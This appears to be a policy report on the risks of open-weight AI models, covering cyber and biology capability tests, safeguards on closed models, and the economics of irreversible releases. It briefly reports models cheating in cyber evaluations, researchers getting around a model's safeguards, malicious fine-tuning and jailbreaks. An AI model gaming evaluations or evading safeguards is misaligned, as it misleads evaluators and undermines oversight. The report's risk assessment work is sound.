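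One set of results came from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. AISI graded the tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. Eighteen suited a technically minded person with little knowledge of security, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

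The other set came mainly from "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | On the 70 tasks | On the simulated network | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
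|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, four months older | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, just under seven months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older | $1.19 |

AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new, so V4-Pro must have been more than seven months behind on that test.

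The figures are approximate for other reasons too. Only eight tasks were at expert level. AISI gave less weight to the network results because it had fewer simulated networks than tasks, and it could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long job. The networks had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In the same month, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which could inflate the scores of both open and closed models. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

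The closed models in the comparison also came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The study therefore could not show how soon open models would make similar jumps.

### What an attack costs

A run on the simulated network cost $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs in pairs, on tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models on other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

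Free weights and rival hosts are supposed to bring prices down, so a competition official would see these numbers as a success, and someone attacking a hospital would pay the same low prices. For the cost of one run with Opus, an attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 51%.

Repetition only helps, though, if the model can sometimes complete the attack, and V4-Pro stalled well before the end of the simulated one. A real company might notice the first few of those 71 attempts. Cheap models also let the company's own security team test its network 71 times. Low prices therefore help attackers most against targets too poorly guarded to notice the failures.

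### Kimi K3 and the models after it

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete The Last Ones. AISI tested it with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and they published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models.

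The agencies concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. One success in ten is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

K3 did worse at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The agencies used ExploitBench, which tests a model on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. According to TechInformed, it scores progress on 16 abilities, up to running any program the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the top level, while the best US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

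The agencies tested the US models with safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Because the public can use a closed model only with its safeguards on, the practical gap between it and K3 is smaller than the difference in their scores, and a criminal refused by the closed service may find K3 more useful.

The Decoder suggests that K3 may be weak at exploits because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of an Anthropic model, as a US official had alleged. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so those outputs would have contained few examples of hacking. If that is right, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

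Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and in September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. By late October, Japan's AI safety institute had found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber capability, which is based on GLM-5.3 and is slightly longer than AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2.

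Tests by the security company Irregular show a similar rise. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, could solve any of its multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 also solved none, but K3 solved one. GLM-5.3 then completed three of 13 at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, in which models must find new flaws in real software.

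On 8 December 2026, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, which compares Moonshot's newer model with a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with better security than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026) gives the scores in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. On a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the model starts outside the network with no password, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. These samples are too small to show which model is better.

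AISI used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it, and the model never refused. A successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost about the same, each success cost roughly $140 on the first network and $420 on the second, far less than the ransom a company might pay. The networks still had no human defenders, and AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find.

Neither model could break into the third network, Zero Energy, which has stronger controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two closed OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into it in every completed run. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag has stayed within AISI's earlier range despite the closed models' large jump in the spring. If the lag stays in that range, open-weight models will be able to break into networks like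 Zero Energy during 2027.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Documented attacks with open-weight models are few and much less ambitious than the tests. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that arrived in emails to government officials. The malware sent requests to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, which generated commands for collecting documents and system details from the infected computer. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence.

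Any competent programmer could have written the commands the model supplied. The attackers used a copy hosted by Hugging Face, which could have cut off their access, but they could then have moved to another host or run the model themselves.

A month later the security company ESET reported ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write its attack code. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, and nobody had used it against a victim.

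The best-known case of AI-run hacking involved a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic knew because it could see the requests, but nobody has such records for a model running on a private computer, so the public record probably undercounts attacks with open weights. The lack of known disasters is more reliable evidence, because a catastrophic attack would be hard to miss even if nobody could tell which model was used.

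### How much models help with biology

Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions of those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9, according to AISI's trends report. That would correspond to a success rate of about 34% with AI if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, or about 82% if half had.

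AISI scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means the protocol lacks an essential component. AISI had some protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores. It also found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments, but they struggled to design plasmids, the small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

Laboratory instructions are easier to write well than to follow. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices do the laboratory work. Their randomised trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks that stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those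 with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight handicap, no effect and more than a doubling, so the trial does not rule out a dangerous amount of help. The results suggest that practical skill was still a serious barrier in mid-2025. They also suggest that AISI's figure of 4.7 should not be read as a multiplier on the chance of an attack, since a feasible protocol is only one of the steps that make up s in the formula above.

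Both studies used models from 2025, so the results are a better guide to what the public can now download than to today's closed models. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. In Meta's own tests in April, the strongest open model was slightly ahead of Muse Spark on biological threats. Some developers filter training data to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but AISI reported in October 2026 that this protection might not survive fine-tuning in open-weight protein models.

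### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

Tests of a model as released can miss what it could do after an attacker modifies it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to measure this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers acted as a well-equipped attacker would, training the model further to make it as capable as possible at biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text.

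The altered model still did worse in both areas than OpenAI o3, a closed model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it requires extra safeguards. The altered model was only slightly better at biology than the open-weight models already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was harder than the one Meta gave Muse Spark in April 2026, which left out malicious fine-tuning. But OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to publish, and the conclusion depends on its choice of o3 as the baseline. A few weeks earlier, it had begun treating its newer ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution. The test also could not include methods developed later, and people can keep improving a published model for years. The finding is good evidence about gpt-oss in 2025, but it does not carry over to K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, which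 are far more capable.

### Who gains from wide access in cybersecurity

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. This is plausible for software, because an attacker has to break into each target, while a company that fixes a flaw can send the fix to every user. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

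Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself when OpenAI models tried to hack into it in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told TechCrunch that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A closed model might have refused some of the defensive work, because a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out.

But a developer can give defenders a head start without publishing weights. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations before wider release, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This helps those organisations and everyone who uses their software, but a small company outside the programme, or one in a country Anthropic does not serve, gains more from weights it can download.

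Fixes also protect only those who have installed them, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how quickly an open model could use that information. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes code changes before the finished update reaches users. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public at release.

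GLM-5.3 broke all six. Each time, it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. The attacks cost about $1,000 each in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No host's safeguards intervened, although the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

Preparing the experiment cost much more. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox and a similar sum on Chrome, where they did not succeed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, making later attacks harder.

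If AI helps defenders publish more fixes, those fixes also give attackers more clues, and the advantage goes to whoever acts first. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Browser makers can shorten the gap further, for example by keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship, but hospitals and factories often run old equipment that they cannot update quickly. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues against Delangue that a hospital cannot change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

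Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more overall, and nobody has measured it. Wide access probably helps defenders most where updates are automatic and attackers most where updates are slow or never come. Delaying a capable model's release by a few months would help software makers and users who update promptly, but it would do little for an organisation that still hadn't installed the fixes when the delay ended.

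### Who gains in biology

The letter's claim about defenders is much weaker for biology. Dario Amodei disputed it in a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, giving biology as his main example. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines.

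Amodei's company sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones. He says it has never asked for a ban and wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. His argument does not depend on his motives, but it assumes that a model can enable an attacker to complete the laboratory work, which was difficult for novices in the 2026 trial. Amodei is describing future models and says that testing should settle the question.

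AI can also help biological defenders by designing vaccines and drugs faster. But defenders would still have to test the products on people, manufacture them and distribute them, and better software speeds up those stages much less. A lag of a few months, long enough to fix thousands of software flaws, is too short to complete them. Defences that work against many pathogens are more promising because governments can build them before anyone knows which virus to expect. These include stockpiles of masks, cleaner indoor air, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The checks would make the materials harder to get, whichever model the attacker used.

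## Why a release cannot be undone, and what follows

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of its ways to correct a mistake. If the model proves dangerous, the developer can't withdraw it, watch for misuse, ban attackers or add protections to copies that other people hold. This is a good reason to wait if waiting would show whether the model is dangerous or give defenders time to prepare. But the decision depends on probabilities that nobody knows well, and market power can also be hard to undo.

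### What the developer gives up

AISI calls the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible". Supporters of open weights accept part of this. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter against premature restrictions, acknowledges that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

A developer that keeps a model's weights can run safeguards outside the model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5, a closed model launched on 9 June 2026. Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous hacking during each conversation and block the answer when they find it. It keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse and shut down attacks. If Anthropic published the weights, only the trained refusals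 would remain.

Keeping the weights also lets a developer fix weaknesses discovered after release. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The change applied to all users, including attackers, who could have kept using the old version if the weights had been public.

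Some control remains after a release, especially over large models. Moonshot could take down its own copy of Kimi K3, and governments could order the big hosting companies to drop the model. This would cut off many casual users, who can't run K3 themselves. It would not stop a state or a well-funded gang that had saved the files, and it would achieve almost nothing against a model that runs on a laptop. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate users. The article likens this argument to a familiar one against gun control. A ban could still deter some people, but it would not remove the copies already saved.

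### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government got two closed models withdrawn. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected security partners. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

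The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026) calls this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 returned for a set of US organisations. The withdrawal worked because customers had only ever used the models through a service. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people around the world would have had three days to copy them before the order, which could not have withdrawn those copies.

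The government may have been wrong to act. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. It had an obvious interest in saying so. But even if Anthropic was right, the government could correct its mistake in under three weeks, whereas nobody could have corrected a mistaken release of the weights.

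The power to withdraw a model also has drawbacks, including some for competition. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the administration took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. A president could block one company's model and let a competitor's through. By mid-October, the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

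Customers abroad learned that they could lose a model overnight. Lawfare describes a loss of trust that will be hard to repair, and reports that the defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open weights so that they could "control their fate". A startup that had built its product on Fable 5 would have had good reason to prefer open weights.

### The value of waiting

Economists have long studied choices in which one option is permanent and the other is not. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, use the example of wild land, which can't be restored once someone builds on it but can still be built on later if left alone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the problem to two periods, where the owner learns the land's future value at the start of the second. An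 owner who considers only today's average costs and benefits may build too soon, because this leaves out the chance to make a better decision with more information. The value of that chance, called the option value, can't be negative because the owner can ignore the information.

Publishing weights is like building on the land. Let B0 be the benefit of releasing a model now rather than one period later, and B1 the benefit from then on. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, and H the harm it will do if it is. Suppose that waiting one period settles whether the model is dangerous, and that the developer then publishes it only if it is safe. The expected results are:

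Release now: B0 + B1 − pH

Wait: (1 − p)B1

Release now is therefore better only if:

B0 > p(H − B1)

The right-hand side is the expected gain from finding out whether the model is dangerous before release. With probability p, the developer learns that it is dangerous and withholds it, avoiding the harm H but giving up the later benefit B1.

Suppose B0 is 2, B1 is 10 and H is 500, all in the same unit, such as billions of dollars. The table shows the expected result of each choice, including one where a delay reveals nothing and the developer then publishes anyway.

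| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait and find out | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.0 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.3% | 10.5 | 9.97 | 8.5 |

At 1%, waiting is better even though releasing the model now has a positive expected value of 7, because waiting loses 2 and yields information worth 4.9. At 0.3%, the information is worth only 1.47, so the developer should release now. The two choices are equal at about 0.41%.

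These results rest on the assumptions that the test is perfect, the weights stay secure during the delay, and nobody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Another assumption is that a dangerous model brings no benefit if the developer keeps it private, although in practice the developer could sell it as a service with safeguards. The calculation also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a certain loss of the same average size, so someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes would wait at a lower value of p.

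Nobody can reliably tell a 0.3% chance of disaster from a 1% chance, but the better choice changes from releasing to waiting between them. If H were 5,000, waiting would be better at any probability above about 0.04%. Better estimates of p and H would therefore do more to settle the dispute than a more elaborate formula. OECD's *Quasi-option value* cites a similar finding from a study of Costa Rica, where option value mattered considerably less than settling basic questions about what the forest was worth.

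### What a delay can reveal

The case for waiting is weaker if people learn little from the delay. The OECD writes that if ignorance cannot be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". In the example, waiting without learning anything reduces the expected benefit from 7 to 5.

Real tests fall between these extremes. If a test detects a dangerous model with probability r and never flags a safe one, the condition for releasing now becomes B0 > r × p(H − B1). At p = 1%, waiting is worthwhile only if the test detects at least 41% of dangerous models. A safety agency that wants a delay should therefore be able to say what it will test for and how often such tests detect the danger.

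Testers can learn a good deal about a model's hacking ability during a short delay. AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its release, though their results left only four days to act. Testing in biology takes longer. In the trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, the laboratory work took novices eight weeks, and the researchers also had to recruit them and analyse the results, so a month's delay would be too short for a trial of that kind.

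People can also learn from real use. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that faster adoption is generally better if regulators discover harms only as people adopt AI. The case is stronger when society can reverse the adoption, which it cannot do once weights are published. Regulators also learn less from published weights, because no company sees how people use private copies. A closed service lets its developer study misuse and still change or withdraw the model. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt a technology gradually at first and then faster as it learns about the risks. Offering a model as a service before publishing its weights would fit that advice.

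But this reason for waiting ends once further tests stop producing information. The developer then has to compare B1 with pH. In the example, at p = 1%, the benefit is 10 and the expected harm is 5, so the developer should release the model despite the remaining doubt. Uncertainty alone does not justify a permanent ban, so anyone who still objects has to argue that p or H is larger.

### Market power can be hard to undo too

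So far the example has treated waiting as fully reversible. But if strong open models arrive late, customers may commit themselves to closed services, hosting companies may fail, and a few firms may gain a position that later releases cannot undo. The competition officials who signed the 2024 joint statement also feared irreversible harm. The OECD describes a similar problem with climate policy, where acting can waste money that can't be recovered and waiting can cause irreversible warming.

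Let q be the increase in the chance of lasting market dominance caused by the delay, and K the damage that this dominance would do. Releasing now is then better if:

B0 + qK > p(H − B1)

With p at 1%, qK would have to exceed 2.9 for release to be better. If K is 100, a delay that raises the chance of dominance by three percentage points is just enough. That is a large effect for a few months' delay of one model, but repeated delays of every strong open model could have it. The argument also depends partly on how well later remedies work. If they would undo half the damage, K falls to 50 and waiting is better again.

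Governments can reduce a company's market power in several ways, all of them slow. They can break up the company, as the US did with AT&T, which dominated American telephone service. The Justice Department sued in 1974, and AT&T gave up its local networks in 1984. Governments can also order a company to share something its rivals need. In September 2025, a US judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, nearly five years after the government sued. New companies can also enter the market without a court's help, as technology changes or customers become dissatisfied.

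Critics reply that such remedies often come too late, and the Microsoft case supports them. In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, partly for using its control of Windows to suppress Netscape's web browser. AOL bought the weakened Netscape in 1999. A judge ordered Microsoft's breakup in 2000, but an appeals court overturned that order in 2001 while upholding the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. In November 2002 a court approved a settlement that required Microsoft to share technical information and let computer makers promote other browsers. By then Microsoft's Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market, and AOL shut down most of what remained of Netscape in 2003.

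The remedy did not save Netscape, and people had little choice of browser for years, but the market eventually recovered. Netscape had published its browser's source code in 1998, and volunteers and the Mozilla organisation developed it into Firefox, released in 2004. Google launched Chrome in 2008, and it overtook Internet Explorer in 2012. The court case left Microsoft less free to punish computer makers for supporting rivals, but Microsoft had also neglected its browser, so it is hard to say how much the case helped. The free code certainly helped, which supports the view that openness makes it easier for competitors to enter a market later.

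Nobody can retrieve a model's weights once they are public. After a dangerous release, governments can still arrest criminals, press companies to fix their software and make biological materials harder to buy. These measures reduce the damage, but the model stays available to the next attacker. Money cannot bring back people killed in a pandemic, but it can repair much of the harm from a monopoly. In 2003, for example, Microsoft paid AOL's parent company $750 million to settle a lawsuit over Netscape.

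The difference is still one of degree. Much misuse of AI consists of fraud and theft, for which victims can sometimes recover their losses. AI may also give a dominant company advantages that Microsoft never had. If its best model helps it build an even better one, it could get far ahead during the years that a court case takes. By the time a court gave rivals the old model, it might not be worth much. The irreversibility argument is therefore convincing for a model that could plausibly help someone kill thousands of people, but much less so for one that makes common frauds somewhat cheaper.

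### What a delay gives defenders and costs competition

Open models already arrive some months after closed ones with similar abilities. According to AISI, this lag gives defenders who can use the best closed systems time to prepare. By the time an open model catches up, its main dangers may be fairly well known, so delaying its release further may reveal little more about them.

Even if nobody learns anything about the model during a delay, the extra time can still help by reducing the harm. Suppose companies fix enough software in that time to cut H from 500 to 200. At p = 1%, releasing after the delay has an expected value of 10 − 2 = 8, compared with 7 for releasing now. This reason to wait is separate from the one Arrow and Fisher gave, and it is strongest where people use the time to reduce the harm.

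The cost to competition of a delay is hard to measure, but earlier estimates suggest its scale. Nagle and Yue's estimate of what open models saved their users in 2025 implies that losing all of them for three months would have cost those users roughly $90 million to $310 million. Delaying only new models would cost less, because customers could keep using the old ones. But this range could understate the cost today, because use of open models has grown quickly since 2025 and the estimate leaves out any rise in the price of closed models.

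Suppose a three-month delay costs $300 million and would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster if one were coming. The delay pays for itself if the chance of that disaster is above 0.3%. This favours delaying a model that testers seriously suspect could cause such a disaster, but not every new model.

Three months is also a long time in this market, where Moonshot's K3.1 Pro appeared about three months after K3. If developers had to delay every open release that long, new models would still arrive steadily, but each would be about one generation older when customers could first download it. Startups doing simple work would hardly notice, but those building coding agents might have to pay closed developers more for the newest abilities.

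A developer could sell access through its own service during the delay, which would preserve some competition. But customers who must keep data on their own computers could not use that service, and other hosts could not compete on price. The developer might also lack the computing power to serve everyone, as Moonshot did with K3, and the customers it turned away would have to use older open models or closed ones.

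## Measuring marginal risk against a baseline

Delaying a model's release makes sense only if the model would add to the danger from tools people already have. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk. Its size depends on the baseline, so the same model can look dangerous compared with a web search but almost harmless compared with the best open model already available. The benefits of release also depend on the baseline, because a new model adds little competition if an equally good one is already free.

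### The 2024 framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of marginal risk to the debate over open weights. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond that posed by closed models or older technologies such as web search. NTIA used the concept in its report five months later. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

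"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" criticised researchers for showing that models produced dangerous information without checking whether people could find it elsewhere. It proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk, adapted from the way security engineers analyse threats to a computer system, and tried them on two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
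|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and who is behind it | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to attack | Individuals or online groups target public figures or people they know |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have free tools that find flaws automatically | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take down known images, but the software has spread widely |
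| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model | Open models can be tailored to one person, and there are documented victims |
| 5. Ask how easily defenders could respond | They can use the same models and know their own systems better | The models run on a phone or laptop, but sites can remove the tailored versions |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in them | Models already released will stay in use |

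Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the search for software flaws but considerable risk in sexual imagery. They gave ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 code containing a recently discovered flaw, and both models spotted it. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably tell an attacker from a programmer, since both might ask it to find flaws in code.

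They then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The exception was a study of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A 2023 study of biological weapons clearly described the threat of untrained people obtaining and creating a pandemic pathogen. But it did not compare the model with the internet, test whether people could jailbreak closed models, or discuss controls on raw materials. A study of disinformation showed that AI made propaganda cheaper to write but left out the probably larger cost of distributing it through accounts that escape moderation.

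Kapoor and colleagues stressed that these gaps did not make the studies wrong. But the studies could not show, on their own, that open models had increased the risk. They also could not show that the risk was low, although people who favour release sometimes read Kapoor's paper that way.

### What researchers have measured since 2024

Later studies filled some of the gaps. AISI's test of virus-recovery instructions and the laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues both compared people using AI with people using only the internet, so they measured what AI adds to a web search. They did not measure what open weights add when closed models are already available.

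OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss compared it with other models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases. But its researchers gave gpt-oss harmful training and tested the rival open models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, without it. Attackers could have trained the rivals in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added.

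*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the best rival open models did about as well.

The 2024 judgement that the added risk from software flaws was low depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 doesn't show that criminals have done the same, but it removes much of the reason for that judgement.

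*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) says most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a way to measure marginal risk. Analysts first use historical frequencies, case studies and expert review to estimate the harm without language models, then estimate the harm with them. This should work well for ransomware, which is common, but will work much less well for engineered pandemics, which have no historical frequency to start from.

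### One release against three baselines

Suppose criminals make 50 serious attempts a year to break into hospital networks, and each success causes $100 million in damage. A developer wants to publish a model that would give each attempt a 24% chance of success. The chances below are invented, and the example assumes that attackers always use the best tool they can get.

| Best tool attackers have | Chance of success | Damage per year | Damage the new model would add |
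|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 5% | $250 million | $950 million |
| Closed models with safeguards | 8% | $400 million | $800 million |
| Best open model already released | 20% | $1,000 million | $200 million |
| The new open model | 24% | $1,200 million | |

A government willing to accept up to $500 million of added damage would allow the release if it compared the model with the best open model, but would forbid the same release if it used a different baseline.

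The comparison with web search shows how much danger AI has added in total. The comparison with closed models shows what open weights as a whole add when AI is otherwise available only through controlled services. Only the comparison with the best existing open model shows what a new release would change, because attackers already have that model and nobody can take it back. That makes it the most useful comparison for deciding on a single release, but it leaves out the danger added by earlier releases.

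The closed-model figure also depends on how well the safeguards work. If jailbreaks raised the chance of success with a closed model from 8% to 18%, the new open model would add $300 million of damage instead of $800 million. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safe, so testers also have to attack the closed models' safeguards. The British and American test of Kimi K3 did not test them, because the agencies ran the US models with their safeguards off.

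*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, the new model adds 20% to the damage done with the best open model, or $200 million. A 20% rise in a crime that costs $5 million a year would add only $1 million.

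### How small steps add up

If officials compare every new model with the latest open one, each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose open models start out causing $1 billion in damage a year, the rule lets each new model raise that figure by up to 20%, and a model that raises it by the full 20% appears every three months. Every model passes, and after two years and eight releases, annual damage has grown to $4.3 billion (1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3). Limiting each increase to $200 million would slow the growth, but annual damage could still reach $2.6 billion in the same period.

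The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to a frog that fails to notice its water slowly heating up.

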